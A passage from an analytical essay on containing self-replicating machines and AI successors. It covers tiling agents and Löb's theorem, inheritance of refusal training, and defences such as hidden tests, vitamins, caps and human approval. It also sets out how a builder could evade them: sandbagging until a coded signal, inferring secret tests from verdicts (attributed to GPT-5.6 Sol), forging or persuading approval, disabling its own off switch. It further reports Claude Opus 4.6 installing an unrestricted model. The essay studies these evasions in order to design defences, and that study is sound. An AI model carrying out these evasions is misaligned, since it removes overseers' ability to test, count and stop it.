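The weak point is the counter for offspring. If it jams, a parent can go on making offspring in the same round without losing another ring, so there is no limit on the number of machines even though the number of generations is still limited. Ellery compares this to cancer and suggests storing a computer virus that activates if a machine starts on a third offspring. The virus would rewrite the machine's neural networks so that they output only their own settings, which makes them useless for anything else. Cutting every connection would be easier, but metals can grow tiny whiskers that might reconnect the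 circuits. The virus adds a layer of protection, but every generation has to inherit it too.

Some living cells get around the limit, in more than one way. Egg and sperm cells, and 85–90% of human tumours, have an active enzyme, telomerase, that rebuilds telomeres. Most other tumours lengthen them by copying telomere DNA from one chromosome to another. A replicator that makes memory rings for its offspring can also make a longer tail. The counter therefore limits a machine that follows its program, but a designer that decides to change the program can get around it.

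Some limits don't have to be inherited. Freitas and Merkle expect replicators to wear out or suffer damage after some number of replications. This limits how many offspring one machine has, but the offspring start out new, so the lineage continues as long as most machines replace themselves before they fail.

### Whether a builder can vouch for its successor

A builder that wanted to keep the restriction could refuse to release any product unless it could prove that the product was safe. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied machines of this kind. They call an agent *tiling* if it will approve the construction of very similar agents, so that the pattern repeats like tiles on a floor. They found that the most natural design fails:

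1. The parent does something only if it can prove, in a formal system T, that the action is safe. It wants to build a child that works in the same way and also uses T.
2. The parent can prove that the child will act only when it has found a proof in T that the action is safe.
3. To conclude that the child's actions really will be safe, the parent also needs to know that what T proves about safety is true.
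4. It can't establish this in T. According to Löb's theorem, T can prove "if T proves this statement, then the statement is true" only for statements that T can prove anyway.

The parent can therefore vouch only for actions it could prove safe itself. It would have to work through the child's decisions in advance, which defeats the purpose of building a child that can think for itself. The problem is most awkward for anyone who wants machines to improve. In *Vingean Reflection*, Fallenstein and Soares want an agent to reason reliably about its future versions even if they are far more intelligent than it is.

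One solution is for the child to use a weaker system than its parent. Let T<sub>1</sub> be T<sub>0</sub> plus the assumption that whatever T<sub>0</sub> proves is true, let T<sub>2</sub> add the same assumption about T<sub>1</sub>, and so on. A parent that uses T<sub>20</sub> can trust a child that uses T<sub>19</sub>, which can trust one that uses T<sub>18</sub>. After 20 generations the lineage reaches a machine that uses T<sub>0</sub>, and that machine can't trust a successor in this way. Starting from an infinite ordinal only postpones the end, because every decreasing sequence of ordinals is finite.

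Yudkowsky and Herreshoff wanted agents that could continue indefinitely, so they saw a line of machines that has to end as a failure. Each child can also prove less than its parent, which is a loss of ability. For the lower-level rule, however, a line of trustworthy machines that has to end is almost exactly what the certifier wants, and it resembles Alexander's theorem about truthful AGIs. But the last machine can still build. It only lacks a proof that its product is safe, which stops it only if it has inherited the requirement to have one.

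Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found ways to avoid a fixed end. In one, the formal system includes a number *k* whose value the agent doesn't know. If the child proves that an action is safe for *k* steps, the parent can conclude that it is safe for *k* − 1, provided *k* is greater than zero. Trust still weakens by one step per generation, but people outside the system can take *k* to be as large as they like. Another construction keeps trust from falling below a certain level, but its agent believes that standard set theory contains a contradiction. Neither construction is a realistic design for a machine.

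A parent machine can compare its child's program with its own to confirm that the child contains the same check, including the requirement to install the check in any machine the child builds. Löb's theorem only prevents the parent from proving that the check gives true answers. If people have good independent reasons to trust the check, each generation can pass it on without that proof.

The theorem also doesn't hold for agents that reason with probabilities, an observation that Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit to Stuart Armstrong. They say one agent trusts another if it wouldn't prefer to modify the other when given the chance. Their simplest theorem concerns an ideal agent that chooses its whole plan of behaviour at once. For any plan that involves modifying itself, another plan produces the same outward behaviour without modification. If the agent's success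 depends only on outward behaviour, the second plan is just as good, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

That is a weak form of stability, because the agent may be indifferent between keeping the restriction and dropping it. Demski and colleagues call their results sketches and find this one unsatisfying, since an agent that decides everything at once never has to trust a later decision. They also warn that a desirable property generally won't persist on its own, because everything the argument for it relies on has to persist too. The theorem applies to behaviour that serves the agent's own goals, so if the lower-level rule interferes with those goals, the agent has a reason to look for a successor without it.

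### Passing restrictions on to new AI systems

An AI system's parameters are roughly like von Neumann's tape. Training stores a model's tendency to refuse certain requests in its parameters, so a system that copies its own files passes that tendency on. Filters in the harness and limits on the data centre's network are not in the parameters, so the copy lacks them unless somebody sets them up again.

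Even refusals that are copied may not last. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone with access to a model's parameters can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse. And a system that installs a different model doesn't pass on its own training. When Claude Opus 4.6 installed Qwen3.5-122B in the experiment by Air and colleagues, the new system had whatever restrictions Qwen's developers had given it.

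Patell and Guest mainly consider whether the United States could reassure its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One option is to build AI systems that can't or won't help with such a threat. But AI systems already help to develop their successors, so a system with this restriction could still help to build one without it. They suggest that each system might assist with AI development only if the successor will have the same restriction, including this condition on its own successors. Morosoph proposed a very similar rule for war robots.

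Patell and Guest expect it to be extremely difficult to make later generations inherit the restriction. Developers can't yet make a single system refuse reliably, and making the refusal last for many generations is presumably harder. Outsiders would also need to know that there were no secret systems, because a guarantee in one lineage doesn't bind another. Patell and Guest also consider a penalty that would automatically disable a country's existing AI systems or weapons if it were caught building AI systems without the required mechanism. They are discussing hypothetical technology, and they report no experiments on whether real systems pass such conditions on.

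Patell and Guest also see a danger in a guarantee that lasts through every generation. Many researchers think people need to be able to change an AI system's goals to correct mistakes, and such a guarantee would probably involve suppressing that ability. The same technology could preserve badly chosen or malicious principles. If people made the lower-level rule permanent and later discovered that dangerous machines scored low on M, the machines would keep applying the wrong measure.

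## Defences against gaming the rule

As long as people can still change M, they can fix it when they learn that dangerous machines score low. They can also add safeguards that work whatever a machine scores, such as making every machine depend on a part that only people can supply. Dependence on a scarce part generally works better against a capable builder, because the builder can freely adjust its products' scores but can't get more of the part by doing so.

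### Choosing the minimum step

Besides ruling out endless small drops, a minimum step between builder and product provides a margin for error. Suppose the builder's score is at most *u* too high, the product's score is at most *d* too low, and the product gains at most *g* points after release. If the certifier requires a step of δ, the product's real level will be below its builder's by at least

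δ − (*u* + *d* + *g*).

If the errors and gains add up to 8 at most, a step of 10 guarantees a real drop of only 2, so a lineage that starts at level 100 could last 50 generations. A step of 20 guarantees a real drop of 12, so the lineage lasts at most 8 generations. But the larger step also prevents a builder at level 100 from making anything that scores above 80, even if it is harmless.

The calculation requires an upper limit on *d*, the amount of ability a product might be hiding, and tests can't establish that limit. A minimum step therefore works well against measurement noise, but it is a poor defence against a product that hides 30 points.

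Random error alone can get a forbidden product approved if its builder makes enough attempts. If random errors in each score have a standard deviation of 3, a product that equals its builder has about a 1% chance of passing with a step of 10. A builder that submits 100 such products, with fresh tests of both machines each time, has about a 60% chance of getting at least one approved. The certifier therefore has to limit submissions or repeat the tests before approving anything.

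### Measuring more things

Using several measures makes it harder to find a dangerous design that scores low, but only if their errors differ. In the earlier model, M had a correlation of 0.8 with danger, and the most dangerous of a million passing designs had an expected danger of +2.1. If the certifier averages four such measures with independent errors, the correlation rises to about 0.94 and the expected danger falls to about +0.8. If all four have the same errors, averaging them changes nothing. For example, combining a worm's byte count, instruction count and Kolmogorov complexity would not help to catch Slammer, which scores low on all three.

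The certifier can also score what a product could readily become, as with M<sub>*B*</sub>, including anything it could form with other machines on the site. This deals with missing parts and divided capabilities, but only those the certifier thinks of, and a capable builder will look for others.

The Foresight Guidelines, which Freitas and Merkle helped draft, grew out of a workshop in Monterey, California, in February 1999. One of the design rules that Foresight Institute published afterwards is to route a device's control signals throughout it, so that its subassemblies don't work independently. For example, the last stage of the imaginary factory 1 does the same job as factory 2, which can copy itself. Anyone who took that stage out would have something close to a replicator, unless the stage needed signals from the rest of factory 1. This design rule doesn't stop a builder from designing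 complete machines that cooperate, such as the miner, parts-maker and assembler, and it probably makes repairs harder.

### Keeping the tests secret

Ofria's programs could evolve to recognise his test because it always used the same inputs. A certifier can vary the tests and disguise them as ordinary work. Suppose a product recognises each disguised test 90% of the time and must recognise every one to avoid exposure. It will avoid exposure about 12% of the time over 20 tests, and about 0.5% of the time over 50. These figures assume that recognising one test doesn't help the product recognise another. If all 50 tests come from the same network address, a product that recognises one can use the address to identify the rest.

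A product can also pass without recognising that it is being tested. It can perform badly everywhere until its builder sends a coded signal, so a certifier who doesn't know the code will never see it perform well. More tests won't help, but further training might, since it was the most effective method in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

Secret tests also become less secret with use. The builder can learn up to one bit of information about the test from each verdict, so 20 verdicts could be enough to pick out one test from about a million. GPT-5.6 Sol has already used its intermediate submissions this way. The certifier therefore has to keep replacing the tests and explain little about why a product failed, which frustrates honest builders who want to fix their products.

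### Who does the scoring

A later version of the guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), relies on professionals, companies and governments to rate their own compliance on scorecards from 0 to 5. Jacobstein cites the US guidelines on recombinant DNA, under which privately funded researchers kept submitting their plans for review even though they didn't have to. This is good evidence that a voluntary code can work among people who want to comply, but a builder that wants to release a replicator can falsely rate itself a 5.

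Independent certifiers may be hard to find in a small field. Freitas and Merkle, who helped to prepare the guidelines, were senior scientists at Zyvex. They report that Zyvex was the first company to support the guidelines and that its president was pleased that they had helped.

Insurers could provide independent checks. Foresight Institute suggests insurance discounts for developers who certify that they follow the guidelines, which would give insurers a financial reason to verify the certificates. That reason is weaker for the worst accidents, because an insurer can't lose more than it owns.

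Making certifiers independent does not improve a bad measure. It also adds a security risk, because outside certifiers need to see the designs, and a dangerous design could leak from any of them.

### Approving only listed designs

If a builder may make only designs on an approved list, it can't search for new ones that exploit M. In the model with a correlation of 0.8, the most dangerous of ten random passing designs has an expected danger of about +0.1, compared with +2.1 for the most dangerous of a million. People can also study each of ten designs for much longer than they could study each of a million, and can demand a proof of safety before listing one.

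The certifier must then check that products match the list. Freitas and Merkle suggest that a replicator could calculate a *checksum*, a short number that depends on all its instructions, and stop building if the number is wrong. This catches accidental changes, but a builder that rewrites the instructions on purpose can replace the expected checksum too, unless people keep the correct value somewhere the builder can't reach.

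The cost is that new products have to wait for approval. Listing a universal constructor would also undo the benefit of having a list.

### Parts that machines can't make

Freitas and Merkle use *vitamin* to mean a part that a replicator needs to complete a copy but can't make itself. If each machine needs one vitamin and people have released only 500, no more than 500 machines can exist at once. This limit doesn't depend on M, the number of generations or the number of products per builder. It also applies to machines that have lost the lower-level rule or ignore it. If the vitamin is a fuel, cutting off the supply stops existing machines as well as new ones.

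Needing a "vitamin", something it can't make itself, doesn't always make a machine safer. The term is used by RepRap, a project for 3D printers that can print many of their own parts. The list in RepRap's *Vitamin* includes motors, microcontrollers, power supplies and bolts. Needing these would do little to contain a printer that could buy things, because ordinary shops sell them. Foresight Institute therefore recommends an artificial fuel or vitamin that doesn't exist in any natural environment.

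Freitas and Merkle describe gut bacteria genetically engineered to lack the gene for making thymidine, a component of DNA. The bacteria get thymidine from the gut and die within 72 hours of leaving it. This confines them to the gut but doesn't give anyone control over their numbers there.

A replicator that can use only a few materials is easier to starve. Freitas and Merkle note that the bacterium *E. coli* has at least 285 systems for taking in substances, while the marine bacterium *Brevundimonas diminuta* can grow on only a few sugars and amino acids.

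The chips an AI system runs on are probably its nearest equivalent to a vitamin, meaning a part that a self-copying machine needs but cannot make. But a limit on advanced chips would not contain a self-copying model small enough to run on a personal computer.

The main drawback is dependence on the supplier. A strike or an accident at the plant that makes the vitamin would stop every machine that uses it, including those doing essential work.

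### Instructions from outside

People can withhold information as well as parts. In the *broadcast architecture*, which Freitas and Merkle adopt for their own design, a central computer sends instructions to many constructors, which carry them out as they arrive. No constructor has a plan of itself. Freitas and Merkle compare the constructors to ribosomes, the parts of a living cell that build proteins by following messages from the nucleus. Sitaker points out that pressing an emergency button at the transmitter stops replication.

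Information is much easier to copy than a physical part. A machine that records the whole broadcast can play it back after the transmitter stops. Even the instructions for the NASA team's lunar factory would fit on a memory card. The constructors must therefore have little memory, and the certifier must make sure no other machine in range is recording. Encryption helps if the constructors also reject old messages.

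Freitas and Merkle list as an advantage that people can quickly redirect the constructors to build something new. Anyone who takes over the transmitter can also redirect every constructor at once. To reduce the risk, Freitas and Merkle favour less abstract instructions. A constructor that can follow only instructions like "move the arm two steps left" can do less by itself than one that can follow "build a factory".

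It also matters what a machine does when it receives no signal. The NASA team suggests in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* (1982) that a signal from Earth could cut the power to any or all of the factories. The team expects this to be fairly easy because a factory produces its power centrally, whereas an organism produces energy in every cell. But if something blocks the signal, the factory keeps running. Freitas and Merkle quote the rules of BattleBots, a televised contest between fighting robots, which instead require a robot to cut power to its weapons and wheels within one second after its remote control stops transmitting. Under this rule, a machine can't keep running by blocking the signal, though it might by faking one.

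### Approval and manual steps

If a human must approve every build, a lineage can grow only as fast as people can review designs. This requirement is stricter than the Beijing red line. At ten minutes per review, one person would need about 175 years of full-time work to review the 2,097,151 machines in the earlier example. Long before then, reviewers would probably start approving designs in batches or without reading them properly.

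A machine might also forge approval, since approval is only a message. A manual step is harder to fake because the machine needs what the person does. Besides carrying parts between robots, a person could load the raw materials or install a final fuse, as Sitaker suggests. This need not take much labour, since one person with a large excavator can load hundreds of tons at a time.

The manual step should be one that no machine on the site can do. Inserting a fuse, for example, is a poor choice where robots can do it. It is also better if the person who does the step knows what the machines are making. Otherwise the step becomes a routine that nobody uses to stop anything.

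### Caps and large machines

A cap on the total number of machines limits lineages that would eventually end but could still grow vast. To enforce the cap, somebody has to count the machines. Foresight Institute recommends that replicating systems generate audit trails and that people be able to trace them. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* also recommends working out how many factories are needed to make the desired amount of product, and building in a counter that stops replication at that number.

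The NASA team also suggests machines that become infertile when they are crowded. This limits their density but not their total number, because a machine that moves to empty ground can reproduce again. A cap on the number of machines doesn't limit their size, so a builder allowed 100 can make each one enormous. The certifier could also cap their total weight or power.

Sitaker would make replicators large. A robot a metre across has about 10<sup>15</sup> times the volume of a cell, so the same volume contains far fewer units that might start replicating out of control. A big machine doesn't have to replicate slowly, because small manipulators can make parts for larger ones. Large machines are also easier to find and count.

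A metre may not be large enough. *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* warns that replicators of 100 to 10,000 kg, much smaller than factories, may be hard to stop once there are many of them, and a metre-wide robot could easily weigh that much. Size is also a weak defence against a builder that replicates on purpose, because the builder needs only one machine to start and may be able to design a smaller one.

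### Products that build nothing

The strictest defence is to release only products that can't build any machines, because then there are no later generations that could lose the restriction. Freitas and Merkle use the term "fertility test" for checking whether a replicator's offspring can make further copies.

Jacobstein argues that advanced nanotechnology could work this way. He defines an *autonomous replicator* as a device that contains both the equipment and the instructions to build its own kind, and says that manufacturing doesn't need one. A factory could instead consist of specialised machines, each "as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket" if removed. Merkle, quoted by Freitas and Merkle, is also willing to give up autonomous replicators that can function in a natural environment.

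The difficulty is deciding what counts as building. Lathes and 3D printers make parts for machines, and few people would want to ban them. If the ban covers only machines that can make complete machines, a group of permitted products could still build one together. A product that builds nothing can still be dangerous, as a weapon is.

### The defences compared

| Defence | Gaming it blocks | Gaming it leaves open | Main cost |
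|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum step | Endless small drops, small errors | Hiding more ability than the margin allows | No products near the builder's level |
| Several measures | Scoring low on a single measure | Blind spots that the measures share | More harmless products fail |
| Hidden tests | Recognising a known test | Waiting for a secret signal | New tests, little feedback for builders |
| Scoring what a product can become or join | Missing parts, upgrades, divided capabilities | Changes the certifier hasn't thought of | Refusal of many general-purpose machines |
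| Independent certifiers | False scores from the builder | A bad measure | More people with access to dangerous designs |
| Listed designs | Searching for loopholes in M | Altered copies, misuse of a listed design | Delays for new products |
| Cap on numbers | Vast lineages | Uncounted or very large machines | Less output, a register to maintain |
| Human approval | Fast, unsupervised lineages | Persuasion, forged approvals | Labour and delay |
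| Vitamin | Replication without supplies | Substitutes, theft, stockpiles | Dependence on a supplier |
| Broadcast instructions | Building from a stored plan | Recordings, a hijacked transmitter | Constant communication |
| Manual step | Unattended replication | Automating the step | Labour |
| Large minimum size | Huge numbers of tiny replicators | Designing a smaller replicator | Bulky, expensive builders |
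| Products that can't build | Later generations | Conversion, cooperation among products | No machines that make machines |

### A builder facing three barriers

Suppose a builder at level 60 wants to fill a region with self-copying mining robots whose real level is 70. The certifier uses a hidden test. Each robot needs a sealed catalyst cartridge that only one plant makes, and no more than 100 robots may exist.

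To get past the test, the builder can design the robot to work at level 50 until it receives a coded radio message. The builder needs a way to hide the robot's higher ability from inspectors and a transmitter that can reach the robot later, but it doesn't need to know what is in the test.

The 100 approved robots come with 100 cartridges. To make more robots, the builder has to steal cartridges, use less catalyst in each robot or find a substitute. If a robot can run on a tenth of a cartridge, the 100 cartridges are enough for 1,000 robots. RepRap's designers can similarly redesign a printer to need fewer bolts. Finding a substitute is harder and probably takes laboratory work that people could notice. But once the builder has one, the vitamin no longer limits any machine that can make or obtain the substitute.

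A builder who exceeds the cap has to hide the extra robots or falsify the register. This is difficult while every robot needs a cartridge, because inspectors can compare the number of robots with the supplier's sales. If the builder uses a substitute for the cartridge, there are no sales to compare, so defeating the vitamin requirement also makes the cap easier to defeat.

The hidden test may not prevent replication. If the builder makes a simple replicator whose real level is 10, the replicator can perform as well as it can on every test and still pass. It then has to get around only the vitamin requirement and the cap. The test remains useful against highly capable products, which can be dangerous even in small numbers.

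### Barriers that fail together

The main objection to all these safeguards is that a capable builder may find a substitute for the vitamin or persuade the person who approves its designs. RepRap's own list of vitamins supports the first worry. It describes them as parts the printers can't make "at least for now", and it includes circuit boards only until somebody finds a way to make them automatically. Persuading the approver may be even easier than finding a substitute, because few people will understand a new design as well as its builder does, and the approver may have to rely on the builder's explanation.

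The usual defence is to use several barriers. Freitas and Merkle say that redundant safeguards can make the probability of various malfunctions arbitrarily low. If a builder has an independent 10% chance of defeating each of three barriers, it has a 0.1% chance of defeating all three.

Now suppose that a single agency writes the tests, sells the cartridges and keeps the register, and that the builder has a 5% chance of gaining control of the agency. Each barrier could still have a 10% chance of failing overall, so someone who examined them one at a time would see no difference. But the chance that all three fail is now about 5%, fifty times higher than if they failed independently.

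Redundancy works better against accidents than against a capable builder. Accidental faults, such as a worn gear and a miscopied instruction, are usually unrelated, whereas a builder can look for one weakness that defeats every safeguard. Jacobstein writes that layers of controls can make designs "arbitrarily safe", but concedes that "a sophisticated and determined adversary" can get around most of them.

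Safeguards inside a machine are especially likely to fail together. The NASA team asks in *1982 Self Replicating Lunar Factory* what is the least sophisticated machine that could find and disable its own off switch. It concludes, without claiming to be certain, that such a machine needs at least four abilities:

- forming new concepts;
- inspecting itself;
- writing its own programs;
- rebuilding itself, especially if the switch is a physical part.

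A machine with all four abilities might also be able to remove its replication counter, change its termination date and replace its checksum. The team considered spreading a safeguard throughout the machine, or leaving it out of the machine's description of itself, but doubted that either would work. The four abilities may not be sufficient, but a capable designer of machines probably has most of them already. It may be more practical to keep those abilities out of the machines it builds.

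Barriers outside the machine can fail together too, so different people should control them, and defeating each should take a different kind of work. Freitas and Merkle distinguish replicators that a single source can control from those that require several sources to cooperate. A rule requiring two approvers is of the second kind, but the second approver adds little if both read the same summary written by the builder. Adding a vitamin to an approval requirement helps more, because a builder that persuades an approver still has to obtain a physical substance. Even then, a more capable builder is more likely to defeat both barriers, so multiplying the probabilities of defeating each will make the combination look safer than it is.

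A small chance of getting past a barrier also adds up over many attempts, so a barrier is much more useful if a failed attempt alerts people, who can then shut the builder down before it tries again.

If every barrier fails, people could use machines to hunt the replicators. The NASA team proposes "predators" that dismantle other machines. It argues that a steadily growing supply of predators can control an exponentially growing population if they destroy machines much faster than the machines replicate. Suppose that replicators double every day and each predator dismantles 100 a day. With 10,000 replicators, people need more than 100 predators to reduce their numbers. A week later there are 1.28 million replicators, and people need more than 12,800 predators. A factory making 100 predators a day would have built only 700 in that week. The predators would also need safeguards, since one that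 can dismantle any unfamiliar machine could do great damage if its builder, or somebody else, changed its targets.
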